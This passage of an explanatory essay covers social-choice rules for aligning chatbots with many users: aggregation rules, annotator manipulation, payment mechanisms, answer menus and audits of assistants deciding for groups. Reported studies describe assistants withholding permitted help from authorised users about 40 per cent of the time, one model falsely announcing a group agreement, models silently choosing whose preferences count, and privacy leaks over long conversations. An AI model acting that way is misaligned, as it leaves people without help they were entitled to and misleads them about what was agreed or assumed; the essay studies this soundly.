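which equals the average at $\alpha = 0$ and approaches the minimum as $\alpha \to -\infty$ and the maximum as $\alpha \to \infty$. The product is not a member, though they say that their results extend to it. They also list the Pigou-Dalton principle among the family's properties, but a positive $\alpha$ breaks it. With $\alpha = 1$, changing two users' scores from 8 and 2 to 7 and 3 lowers the rating from 7.3 to 6.3. Their guarantee resembles that of Zhong and colleagues, multiplied by a constant that depends on $\alpha$, so it does not settle how much more data the maximum needs than the average.

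If every predicted score is at most half a point off, then the average, the minimum and the maximum are also at most half a point off, which helps explain the similarity. The product rule is more sensitive to errors when a score is near zero. Scores of 9 and 1 have a geometric mean of 3, but if both predictions are half a point too low, it drops to 2.1. The constant $c$ limits this effect by keeping scores away from zero.

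Rules with the same formula can also need different amounts of data in practice, because $C$ depends on the best policy, which differs from rule to rule. The minimum rule, for example, may favour compromise answers that appear in few comparisons. More importantly, these guarantees allow for the worst case, in which all the errors are in the same direction. When the errors are in different directions, the rules behave very differently from one another.

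### The luckiest of a thousand estimates

If ten users like an option equally, and each predicted score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the ten predictions is about 1.54 points too high on average, and the lowest is about 1.54 points too low. The average of the ten predictions has a typical error of 0.32 points in either direction, because most of the individual errors cancel.

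If every option's rating were 1.54 too high, the ranking would stay the same. Estimation errors cause problems when the system chooses the best of many options, as the following calculations for 100 options show. In the last row, one option is truly 1 point better than the rest for all ten users.

| | Maximum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error in one option's rating | +1.54 | 0 | −1.54 |
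| Mean error in the winner's rating, 100 equal options | +3.24 | +0.79 | −0.26 |
| Chance of choosing the better option | 15% | 73% | 34% |

With ten users and 100 options, the maximum rule picks the option with the highest of 1,000 predictions, so one large overestimate is enough to make an option win. Under the average rule, the other nine predictions for that option dilute the error. Under the minimum rule, an option can win only if none of its ten predictions is far too low, and even good options often have one that is.

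The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but a mistake in the shared matrix $U$ can affect everyone's scores together. If half of each error's variance is common to all ten users, the average rule's typical error rises from 0.32 to 0.74. The maximum's upward bias falls from 1.54 to 1.09, because the common part doesn't spread the predictions out. The average rule still does better than the maximum, but by a smaller margin than when the errors are independent.

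Estimation errors affect users with little data the most. Errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a group with a hundredth as many comparisons as another has errors about ten times as large. Suppose the standard deviation of the errors is 2 for one of ten users and 0.5 for the others. Among 100 equally good options, the maximum rule will nearly always pick one whose predicted score for the first user is about 5 points too high. The choice appears to favor that user but results from an error in their predicted score. Under the minimum rule, errors about the same user can eliminate an option they like. Under the average rule, these errors typically move an option's rating by only 0.2 points.

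Using pessimistic estimates changes which mistake the system makes. Suppose all ten users have a predicted score of 6 for an option, but the data are consistent with scores as low as 5.5 for nine of them and 3 for the tenth. A pessimistic maximum rule rates the option 5.5, and the tenth user has no effect on the rating. A pessimistic minimum rule rates it 3, as if the tenth user were badly off, when the developer only knows less about them. More comparisons from that user would help under either rule.

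### Exaggerating to win

With honest reports, a score of 10 means that a user loves an option. On a scale from 0 to 10, each rule gives a dishonest user a different kind of power:

- Under the maximum rule, any user can lift a favourite to the top by reporting 10. If everyone does this, all the favourites tie.
- Under the minimum rule, any user can block an option by reporting 0, unless every option has a 0 from somebody. The product rule gives users the same veto.
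- Under the average rule, one user among $n$ can move an option's rating by at most $10/n$, or 0.1 points when there are 100 users.

The limit of $10/n$ protects a group only if the others' preferences are strong enough. Suppose nine users score option A at 6 and B at 5, while the tenth scores A at 5 and B at 6. A wins by 59 points to 51. If the tenth user reports 0 for A and 10 for B, B wins by 55 to 54.

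A majority can do more damage by exaggerating together. If eight users score P at 6 and Q at 5, and two score P at 0 and Q at 10, Q has the higher average, 6.0 against 4.8. If the eight instead report 10 for P and 0 for Q, P wins by 8 to 2. The other two can't counter this by exaggerating, because their scores are already at the ends of the scale. The average rule therefore protects a minority with strong preferences only if the majority reports its own mild preferences accurately.

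Annotators who only choose between two answers can also exaggerate their preferences by choosing more consistently. With a choice sharpness of 1, someone who picks an answer 99 per cent of the time instead of 73 per cent appears to prefer it by 4.6 points instead of 1.

Users can also lie about their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example for MaxMin-RLHF, to which I have added names. Answer A scores 0.5 for humour and 0.5 for detail, while answer B scores 0.75 for humour and 0 for detail. Ann cares only about humour, and Ben gives each quality a weight of 0.5.

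| Answer | Ann, honest | Ann, false | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

With honest reports, the minimum rule picks A. If Ann pretends to dislike detail as much as she likes humour, the rule picks B, which she prefers. A similar lie works under the average rule.

Every method that removes the incentive to lie has a drawback. Under the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, if three or more options can win, the only deterministic voting rule that never rewards lying is a dictatorship. Kleine Buening and colleagues build on this theorem and prove that any training method that never rewards lying can, in the worst case, deliver as little as $1/n$ of the best possible average, where $n$ is the number of annotators.

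Their compromise is to estimate how much weight each annotator gives each feature and take the median for every feature. An annotator already above the median can't raise it further by exaggerating. Annotators therefore gain little by lying, provided that the system can adjust each feature of its answers independently. But the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. In the financial-aid example, mentioning the grant raises the average score but makes the answer slightly worse for the median user, so this method would leave the grant out.

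Developers can test a system by searching for the false report that benefits a user most. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that a weak search makes a system look safer than it is. They list manipulation among the field's open problems.

### Charging people for their influence

Park and colleagues propose a way to give annotators an incentive to report honestly. In their setup, each annotator divides 100 per cent among the possible answers instead of picking one. They first show that annotators can gain by lying under a minimum-type rule, which takes the lowest share for each answer and rescales the results. Suppose one annotator's true preference is 60–40 and all the others report 20–80. If the first annotator reports honestly, the result is 33–67. By reporting about 87–13 instead, the first annotator can move the result to 60–40, however many others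 there are.

Their remedy adapts the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from auction theory, which charges each person for the loss they cause to everyone else. Suppose option A is worth \$6 more than option B to Ann, while B is worth \$3 more than A to Ben and \$2 more to Cat. A wins because \$6 is more than the \$5 total for B. Ann pays \$5, the amount Ben and Cat lose because they would have had B without her. Ben could make B win by falsely claiming that it is worth \$10 more to him, but he would then pay \$4 (Ann's loss of \$6 minus Cat's gain of \$2) for a result worth only \$3 to him.

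For divided opinions, let $D(P_j, O)$ be the distance between annotator $j$'s reported opinion and the collective opinion $O$. The system chooses the $O$ with the smallest total distance and charges annotator $i$

$$\sum_{j \neq i} D(P_j, O) - \min_{p} \sum_{j \neq i} D(P_j, p).$$

Annotator $i$ wants to minimise the sum of this charge and the distance between $O$ and their own true opinion. The last term of the charge doesn't depend on their report. The rest of this sum is the total distance between $O$ and everyone's opinions, which the system minimises if annotator $i$ tells the truth.

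The argument depends on the system minimising a sum. *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings* (2024) cites a theorem that if there are at least three outcomes and people's scores are unrestricted, payments can ensure honest reports only under rules that maximise a weighted sum of the scores plus a fixed bonus for each outcome. These rules include the average but not the maximum or minimum. Park and colleagues obtain other ways of combining opinions by changing the distance $D$. Honesty is then optimal only if the chosen formula matches annotators' actual dissatisfaction, which a designer can't control.

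The proof also assumes that people value money and the result on a common scale. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges as taxes, or that an AI company could build them into annotators' pay. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) tested another payment scheme on simulated groups that valued helpfulness, harmlessness or humour, and found that reporting truthfully was among the best strategies. Neither the proof nor the simulations show how real people would respond.

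For annotators, deductions from pay are at least feasible. But many annotators will never use the chatbot they help to train, so they may not care about the result. An annotator who doesn't care can avoid the deduction by reporting whatever they expect the others to say, so the scheme could suppress the minority judgments the developer wanted to collect.

Users care about the result, but few would agree to pay to state their preferences, and Kleine Buening and colleagues say payments are often impractical. Users whose opinions differ most from everyone else's would tend to pay the most, because they shift the collective opinion furthest. The same charge also deters poorer users more than richer ones.

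The payments also don't stop people from coordinating their lies. If Ben and Cat each claim that B is worth \$10 more to them, B wins by 20 to 6. B would still win by 10 to 6 if either one were left out, so neither changes the result alone and neither pays anything.

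## Offering several answers instead of one

Users can gain by exaggerating or coordinating the preferences they report because the system gives everyone the same answer. But two people who ask a chatbot the same question don't need the same reply. Letting each person choose from a short list of answers removes much of the conflict between them.

Suppose 70 per cent of users score answer A at 8 and answer B at 2, while the other 30 per cent score A at 2 and B at 8.

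| What the system does | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives A | 8 | 2 | 6.2 |
| Lets each user choose A or B | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Gives A 70% of the time, otherwise B | 6.2 | 3.8 | 5.48 |
| Gives A half the time, otherwise B | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

The menu gives everyone their favourite. A random draw often gives people the answer they don't want, and its average is always below A's 6.2 because B alone averages only 3.8, but it does help the minority. When the rules are applied to users' expected scores, the minimum rule picks the even draw. The product rule picks a draw that gives A five times in six, with expected scores of 7 for the majority and 3 for the minority. If everyone scored their less preferred answer at 0, the product rule would choose the 70–30 draw.

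### The maximum over answers

The value of a menu $S$ is the score that each user gives to their favourite answer on it, averaged over the users:

$$V(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x \in S} u_i(x).$$

A set of answers is scored by taking each user's rating of their favorite answer in the set, then averaging those ratings with every user counting equally. This is very different from the maximum rule, which rates a single answer by the user who likes it most and then gives that answer to everyone.

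For the ten users who chose between P, Q and R, the maximum rule picked R, but the best menu of two leaves R out:

| Menu | Seven users | Two users | One user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 8 | 6 | 6 | 7.4 |
| P and R | 8 | 2 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Q and R | 6 | 6 | 10 | 6.4 |

Adding Q to P gains 4 points for each of three users, while adding R gains 8 points for one.

The idea comes from a rule for electing committees, which *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) credits to Chamberlin and Courant. Their 1983 rule uses ranks instead of scores and treats each voter as represented by the committee member they rank highest. Committee members may represent groups of very different sizes, and *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation* (2013) suggests correcting for this by weighting their votes. A menu doesn't need this correction because its answers don't vote.

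Finding the best menu can take a lot of computation, because there are almost four million ways to choose four answers from 100. A shortcut is to start with the best single answer and keep adding whichever answer raises the total most. Munagala, Shen and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Algorithms for Multiwinner Elections and the Chamberlin-Courant Rule*, prove that with ranks as scores, this method reaches at least $1 - 2/(k+1)$ of the best possible total for a menu of $k$ answers. That is 60 per cent for four answers and 80 per cent for nine.

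If the menu is too short to include every camp's favourite, the choice of rule matters again. Suppose it has room for two answers, and camps of 50, 30 and 20 per cent each score their own favourite at 8, the other camps' favourites at 2, and a compromise at 5. Offering the two larger camps' favourites gives the highest average, 6.8, but leaves the smallest camp at 2. Offering the largest camp's favourite and the compromise gives an average of 6.5, and nobody gets less than 5. An egalitarian version of the committee rule, based on the worst-represented voter, would choose this second menu.

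### What a wider choice is worth

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated how much users would gain from a choice of ten answers. They first estimated how much tastes vary, using about 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. They then simulated 1,000 users and gave each one an answer from one of ten models on 4,916 prompts. The baseline was to always give users the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest average score in their test.

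| How the system chooses | Wins against the baseline |
|---|---|
| Best of ten answers for the average user | 54% |
| One model per user, for all prompts | 55% |
| Best of ten answers for each user | 65% |

Most of the gain therefore came from knowing the user. For 53 per cent of users, the best single model differed from the best model for the average user. Part of the gain came from having ten attempts to choose from, since picking each user's favourite among ten answers from Gemini alone won 61 per cent of the time.

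These are predictions from a statistical model, and no real user chose from the ten answers. The estimates also assume that a user's tastes stay the same across prompts. Many of the differences were about presentation. For example, 46 per cent of users disliked emoji, and 42 per cent preferred an answer without a table.

On questions of value, several answers from one AI model may be too similar to give users much choice. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide disagreement within each country about which answers to everyday questions were best. The 21 language models they tested were much more alike. Nearly all the models' English answers favoured secular over traditional values, and self-expression over economic and physical security. When the researchers drew four answers from the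 same model, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Someone who tells a chatbot about a bereavement and wants a religious answer could therefore be offered only secular ones.

Making the models' choice of words more random did not reliably help. Asking for all four answers in one prompt, and instructing the models to represent diverse values, raised the share from 15 to 60 per cent. Variety among the answers matters for training as well as for giving users a choice, because annotators can't reveal a preference for an answer they never see.

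### Reward models that reproduce the split

A developer who wants to offer several answers needs to know which views those answers should represent. MaxMin-RLHF sorts annotators into groups, which requires a record of who made each choice. The method in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) needs only the percentage of annotators who prefer each answer in a pair. It learns a small set of reward models, called an ensemble, with weights that add up to 1. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that score the first answer higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it.

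Let $p$ be the annotators' share for a pair and $\hat p$ the ensemble's. The researchers allow a small average error, measured over prompts and pairs of answers:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat p - p)^2\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the typical error is about 10 percentage points.

One reward model per annotator would match every split exactly but would be impractical. Halpern and colleagues prove that $1/(4\varepsilon)$ models, rounded up, are enough to keep the average squared error across pairs to at most $\varepsilon$, however many annotators there are. Suppose a developer drew $k$ annotators at random and copied their preferences into $k$ equally weighted models. If a share $p$ of all annotators prefers one answer in a pair, the expected squared error for that pair would be $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. At least one possible draw must do as well as the average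 draw, so an ensemble of $k$ models with an average error of at most $1/(4k)$ exists. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 25 models are enough.

The guarantee concerns the average error, so it offers little protection to very small groups. A random draw of 25 annotators has about a 60 per cent chance of including no one from a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population. Leaving that group out changes each pair's percentage by at most 2 points, which adds at most 0.0004 to the squared error.

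A second theorem shows that a developer can remove extreme reward models without losing too much calibration. A model's extremeness is measured by how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator, so the measure can't distinguish a harmful view from an unpopular one. Suppose 10 per cent of annotators disagree with the other 90 per cent on every pair, and the ensemble has one model for each group. The minority's model disagrees with a random annotator 90 per cent of the time, and the majority's model 10 per cent of the time, so some settings the theorem allows would remove the minority's model.

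Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with known percentages. The researchers therefore build an approximate one step by step:

1. They train a reward model on the percentages, without first reducing them to majority labels.
2. They subtract the ensemble's current percentages from the annotators' and train another reward model on the difference.
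3. They add this model, adjust all the weights to reduce the error, and repeat.

If 60 per cent of annotators prefer answer A to B and the first model scores A higher, the ensemble starts at 100 per cent for A. This is 40 points above the annotators' share, and the gap pushes the next model towards B. Weighting the two models 0.6 and 0.4 would then match the annotators' split.

Halpern and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3-8B on four datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair. The annotators were people in three datasets and other reward models in the fourth. The benchmark was the best possible single model that always sides with the majority, treating a 75–25 split as 100–0. On held-out prompts, ensembles of two to four models already had a lower error than this benchmark, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

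The benchmark is easy to beat in one respect, because the Bradley-Terry formula can turn an ordinary reward model's scores into percentages between 0 and 100. The researchers also had every reward model rank the same 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, rather than training a chatbot on each model, and found that the rankings differed. The top-ranked answers they print, from prompts they selected as illustrations, differ mainly in tone and emphasis. For the question of whether the Bible is based on facts, for example, all five models shown ranked a cautious answer first.

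Matching the annotators' split on every pair does not guarantee a good menu, either. Suppose half the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits fifty-fifty, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. An ensemble could therefore fit the first population's pairwise preferences perfectly but have the second population's rankings. A menu of its favourites would then contain B and C but not A, the first choice of half the annotators. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit of pairwise data.

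### Showing, selecting or sampling

A developer can use the ensemble in three ways: show answers from several policies, select the policy that best suits the user, or draw one at random according to the weights. In the example with A and B, showing both gives everyone 8 points, and so does selecting correctly for each user. If the system selects correctly with probability $a$ for every user, the average is $2 + 6a$, which exceeds the 6.2 from always giving A only if $a$ is above 0.7. Below that accuracy, always giving A is better on average, though the minority might still prefer that the system try to select for each user.

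Drawing an answer at random requires no knowledge of the user. It is most useful where variety is valuable in itself, as in story writing. Halpern and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey that it stops a system from reusing the same few high-scoring answers.

A model can match the percentages of a whole population and still misrepresent the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with two equally large groups. Option A is preferred by 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other. A model that swapped the two figures would still match the overall fifty-fifty split. They therefore treat covering the range of views, following a stated perspective and matching population shares as separate goals, each needing its own test.

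### Influence in proportion to numbers

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim to train a model that chooses among answers at random, with each answer's probability reflecting how many users like it best. Ordinary RLHF and Nash learning can instead give the answer favoured by a bare majority every time.

The simplest proportional method is called random dictatorship, which picks a random user and gives that user's favourite. It requires knowing everyone's favourite, and the example with A, B and C shows that pairwise percentages don't reveal this. Kim and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit for each group. Everyone whose favourite is $y$ would choose it over any rival, so their share can't exceed the answer's worst result:

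$$m(y) = \min_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z).$$

The policy gives each answer with probability proportional to $m(y)$.

In the earlier example, six annotators ranked three answers X, Z, Y and four ranked them Z, Y, X. Each answer's lowest share of the votes against another answer is 60 per cent for X, 40 for Z and 0 for Y, so the policy gives X 60 per cent of the time and Z 40 per cent, which exactly matches the groups' sizes. When every pair among A, B and C splits fifty-fifty, the policy gives each answer a third of the time. Each half of the population then gets its favourite a third of the time, which is two thirds of its proportional share of one half.

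The researchers prove that their rule satisfies four conditions:

- Monotonicity: if an answer moves up in people's rankings, its probability never falls.
- Pareto efficiency: the policy favours an answer that everyone prefers to another.
- Population-proportional alignment: every group's favourite gets at least some fraction $\alpha$ of the group's share. The size of $\alpha$ depends on the population.
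- Population-bounded manipulability: by misreporting its rankings, a group with share $w$ can't raise its favourite's probability above $(1+w)/2$.

The third condition can be weak, because no method that uses only pairwise percentages can guarantee an $\alpha$ above $2/M$ for every population with $M$ answers. With ten answers, that limit is 0.2. The fourth condition is also loose in the worst case, since it would allow a group making up 30 per cent of the population to get its favourite answer up to 65 per cent of the time.

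Proportional influence conflicts with majority rule, because no method can satisfy the third condition and also always give the Condorcet winner. Kim and colleagues multiply each $m(y)$ by $e^{\kappa m(y)}$ before rescaling, and the developer chooses $\kappa$ to set the compromise. Setting $\kappa = 0$ gives the original rule. In the example with X and Z, $\kappa = 5$ raises X's probability from 60 to 80 per cent, and larger values bring it closer to 100.

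The test of the rule used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The win rate is how often people would prefer the chosen film to a random one. The value of $\alpha$ is for the group that the policy served worst relative to its size.

| Method | Win rate | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 78% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77% | 0 |
| Proportional rule, $\kappa = 0$ | 60% | 0.49 |

The 18-point fall comes from often recommending films that most people like less. However, every group saw its favourite at about half its proportional rate or more. The rule also reduced the gain from manipulation. A group that misreported its rankings gained an average of 6.1 percentage points for its favourite under RLHF, but less than 0.1 under the proportional rule with $\kappa = 1$.

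The results for language models were less clear. When Qwen2.5-3B was trained to answer questions about favourite colours, the proportional rule reached an $\alpha$ of only 0.09, and its win rate was 62 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for DPO. With simulated groups that wanted different styles of answer, the rule raised $\alpha$ from 0.38 to 0.50 and barely changed the win rate. The rule targets only first choices, so it isn't designed to find a compromise that everyone ranks second.

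### A personal model for every user

Personalisation goes further and predicts the best answer for each individual. PAL, a method Chen and others published in 2025, represents each user as an ideal point in a common space. Like the shared models of Zhong and colleagues, it can use other people's choices to learn about a new user.

In the simulations by Fradkin and colleagues, ten comparisons per user closed 29 per cent of the gap between choosing for the average user and knowing each user's tastes, and forty closed 58 per cent. A simpler approach was to describe the user's tastes to Gemini in the prompt, for example a liking for concise answers. This beat the baseline 68 per cent of the time, slightly more often than choosing among ten models did, though the advantage depended on how much users valued links. In the statistical model, a link adds to an answer's appeal whether or not it works.

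The main objection is that always giving people answers they like may reinforce the views they already hold. The 2026 survey and the work on pairwise calibration both raise this concern, which is partly why the latter recommends small ensembles. The risk is small if personalisation only removes emoji, but more serious if it decides which side of a political question a user hears. A menu of answers at least shows users what other people might choose. Accuracy can also suffer, since Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16 per cent of users give it no weight when comparing answers. None of these studies measured whether personalised answers changed anyone's beliefs.

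### When one answer has to serve everyone

Separate answers don't help people who must share the result, such as a family choosing a holiday. Taking turns helps only if they will choose again. A law or a joint public statement also needs a single text, even if each reader would prefer a different version.

For such decisions, Shapira and colleagues suggest building a small portfolio of policies for the decision-maker to choose from. It contains a nearly optimal policy for each of many aggregation rules, so people can compare the results before committing to a rule. For the ten users, a portfolio of P and Q would contain the winner under every power mean with $p$ below about 8.7. The decision-maker would still have to pick one of the two for everybody.

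Safety limits also have to apply to every answer on a menu. The menu's value is based only on the users' own scores, not on harm to others, so instructions for building a weapon would raise it if some users wanted them. Choosing an answer at random doesn't solve this, because if such instructions come up 5 per cent of the time, someone who asks 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting them. For highly contested or sensitive questions, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing the population's split, but they warn that frequent refusals make a system less useful and that apparently neutral wording can hide a bias.

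## Chat assistants deciding for more than one person

Two friends who ask a chat assistant to pick a restaurant need a single answer, and they rarely say how the assistant should combine their tastes. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested what three models do with such requests: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each request gave two users' ratings of five options and asked for one joint choice. In one case the ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, were:

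| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lowest | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Highest | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

In this example, the user typing the request rates option C 1 out of 10 and option D 4, and a second user rates them 9 and 4. The average and maximum rules pick C. The minimum rule picks D, as does the product rule, by 16 to 9. In the power-mean family, the winner changes at exactly $p = 0.5$, where the square roots of the two ratings add up to 4 for both options. An assistant that follows the average rule therefore recommends an option that the person asking rated 1 out of 10.

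### Two thousand pairs of users

Du drew 1,000 sets of ratings at random and took another 1,000 from MovieLens, where people rate films from half a star to five stars. In 600 of each group of 1,000, the average and minimum rules picked different options. In another 200, both users had the same favourite, and in the remaining 200, their favourites differed but the two rules picked the same option.

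Each model saw every set of ratings with three versions of the request:

- Rule left open: the user asked only for a joint recommendation.
- Choice kept: the user told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to ask first if reasonable approaches led to different options.
- Choice delegated: the user let the model pick a reasonable approach and asked for a brief explanation.

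This produced 18,000 answers. Where the two rules disagreed and the request left the rule open, GPT picked an option in 93.3 per cent of cases, Qwen in 96.1 and Claude in 97.9. All three always picked an option when the user delegated the choice, but they picked one in only 1 of 3,600 answers when the user kept it. In nearly all the other 3,599, they explained which option each rule would produce and asked which rule to use. The models could therefore explain the problem clearly, but they seldom raised it unless the user had.

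Even when told to ask first, the assistants usually answered if both users had the same favourite. GPT recommended it every time, Claude 98.5 per cent of the time and Qwen 82.8 per cent. When the favourites differed but the two rules agreed, the figures were 1 per cent for GPT, 65 per cent for Claude and 20 per cent for Qwen. GPT's caution in those cases is defensible, because other rules may disagree. For example, if two users score X at 7 and 7, Y at 10 and 3, and Z at 3 and 9, the average and minimum rules both pick X, but the maximum rule picks Y.

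The next table shows how often the models chose the average rule's winner when the average and minimum rules disagreed. Nearly all their other choices were the minimum rule's winner.

| Model | Random ratings, rule left open | Random ratings, delegated | Film ratings, rule left open | Film ratings, delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
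| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

The restaurant a pair of users gets could therefore depend on which company's assistant they use. When the choice was delegated, GPT and Qwen recommended C for the ratings above, and Claude recommended D. Delegating moved Claude and Qwen towards the average rule on both kinds of ratings, but moved GPT away from it on the random ones. The request for an explanation, which only the delegated version included, may have caused some of these shifts.

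When Du named the rule, the three models found the right option in all 1,500 trials, so faulty arithmetic doesn't explain the differences. But when the request didn't name a rule, repeating it changed the choice in 8 per cent of cases for GPT, 10 per cent for Qwen and 20 per cent for Claude. Presenting the same ratings as ratings of restaurants or trips changed the choice in 14 to 24 per cent of cases.

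Claude's choices depended mostly on the ratings, even though they matched neither rule consistently. If it had tossed a coin weighted to pick the average rule's winner 44 per cent of the time, two tosses would have disagreed about half the time, and Claude changed its choice far less often than that. The same is true of Qwen. GPT's rare departures from the average rule on random ratings could be chance, because two tosses of a coin weighted at 95.5 per cent would disagree in about 9 per cent of cases, close to the 8 per cent in which Du found that GPT changed its choice.

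Claude and Qwen may have followed something between the two rules, or weighed how much one user would lose. Du's categories can't show whether they did, because one choice can fit more than one rule. C fits both the average and maximum rules, and D fits both the minimum and product rules.

The audit covers only pairs of users, single requests and numerical ratings. It also treats both users' scales as comparable. The MovieLens users had rated films separately and never had to watch one together. The results may not hold for later versions of the models.

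Friends who state their wishes in words usually leave gaps, and models also tend to fill these without saying so. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, asked four somewhat older models questions that the stated preferences did not settle. Suppose someone ranks a beach above a museum and a museum above a hike. This doesn't show whether they would prefer a trip with only the beach to one with the museum and the hike. On such questions, all four models almost always chose the bundle with the top-ranked item, even when the other bundle had 20 items. They rarely said that this was an assumption. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped in some tasks, but it also led one model to choose that answer when the preferences did settle the question.

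### A model that picks the rule

A designer can instead have a model choose among known rules for each group. Waterschoot and colleagues built such a system in 2026 and included it in their comparison of fixed rules for five friends choosing a restaurant. The system works in three steps:

1. It works out what each of six rules would recommend: average, minimum, maximum, majority, approval voting and turn-taking.
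2. A small language model predicts how people would rate each recommendation for fairness, for the friends' satisfaction and for consensus, meaning whether the friends would agree on it. It makes five predictions for each recommendation.
3. The system gives the group the recommendation with the highest average prediction.

The researchers had trained the model on people's ratings from the earlier study by Barile and colleagues, and on a larger model's written reasons for those ratings. In effect, the system gives the group whichever of the six results the model predicts onlookers will like best.

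Each participant judged four groups under a single method. These are some of the average ratings, on a scale from −3 to 3:

| Method | Fairness | Satisfaction | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule chosen by the model | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Turn-taking | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Minimum | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Maximum | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The model did slightly better than turn-taking and the average rule. Across all types of group, the method used made a statistically significant difference only to consensus.

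In the four groups where one member disagreed with the other four, the model chose the average rule twice and turn-taking twice. Participants thought the friends would be significantly more satisfied with the model's choices than with those made by the maximum or majority rule. They also thought the friends would be significantly more likely to agree on the model's choices than on the majority rule's, but they did not rate the model's choices as significantly fairer. The model used the maximum rule only for friends with similar tastes, both in the study and in 40 other groups that the researchers generated.

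Choosing a rule case by case helped most in groups with two camps. The model picked a different rule for each of these four groups, and participants rated its choices significantly higher for fairness and consensus than the average rule's choices.

All these ratings came from people outside the group, so the model has learned what onlookers consider fair to a dissenting member, which may differ from what that member would accept. It also needs 30 predictions for each group, which can take several minutes on some hardware.

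### Users with different authority

At work, users often don't count equally. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe an assistant that serves several people as choosing the action $x$ that solves

$$\max_{x \in F} \sum_i w_i\, u_i(x).$$

The weight $w_i$ sets user $i$'s priority, and $F$ is the set of actions that the organisation's policy allows. This is the average rule with unequal weights, plus limits that no benefit to users can override. The scores $u_i$ can include how well an action protects a user's privacy.

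For the two users above, the formula picks C if they have equal weight and D if the first user's weight is more than 1⅔ times the second's. Strict authority is the extreme case, in which a junior user's wishes matter only if they don't conflict with a senior user's. If the first user is in charge, B and D tie at 4 on that user's ratings, and the second user's ratings break the tie in favour of D. If the second user is in charge, C wins, no matter how many junior users hate it.

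Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on three tasks with invented employees. In the first, the model had to decide which of several users' requests to accept when some conflicted, such as when a chief executive wanted to halt a project and an engineer wanted to continue it. In the second, it had to protect information that only named users could see, such as a salary database, while others tried to get it with false claims or pressure. In the third, it had to find a meeting time that suited every required participant, with all participants weighted equally.

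The table below shows the scores of four of the strongest models. The first column combines precision, the share of accepted requests that were valid, with recall, the share of valid requests that the model accepted.

| Model | Accepting the right requests | Keeping information private | Serving authorised users | Arranging a valid meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
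| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing, but about 40 per cent of the time it failed to give authorised users what they asked for. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth, a decline that a single test question would have missed.

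Scheduling meetings was the hardest task. Even the best model failed in a fifth of cases, and success fell as groups grew from two people towards 20. One older model, Llama-3-70B, announced that the group had agreed on Wednesday at 10:30 after a participant had said he could not come then because of system maintenance. Success for four models rose by 15 to 32 points when a single organiser spoke for everyone, with the same calendars. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in keeping track of who said what, which an assistant must do before it can apply any aggregation rule.

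Models may also give some users weight that nobody assigned them. In one variant, the instructions gave the most authority to the person with the most junior job title, because that person owned the task. Three of the four models tested were unaffected, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points.

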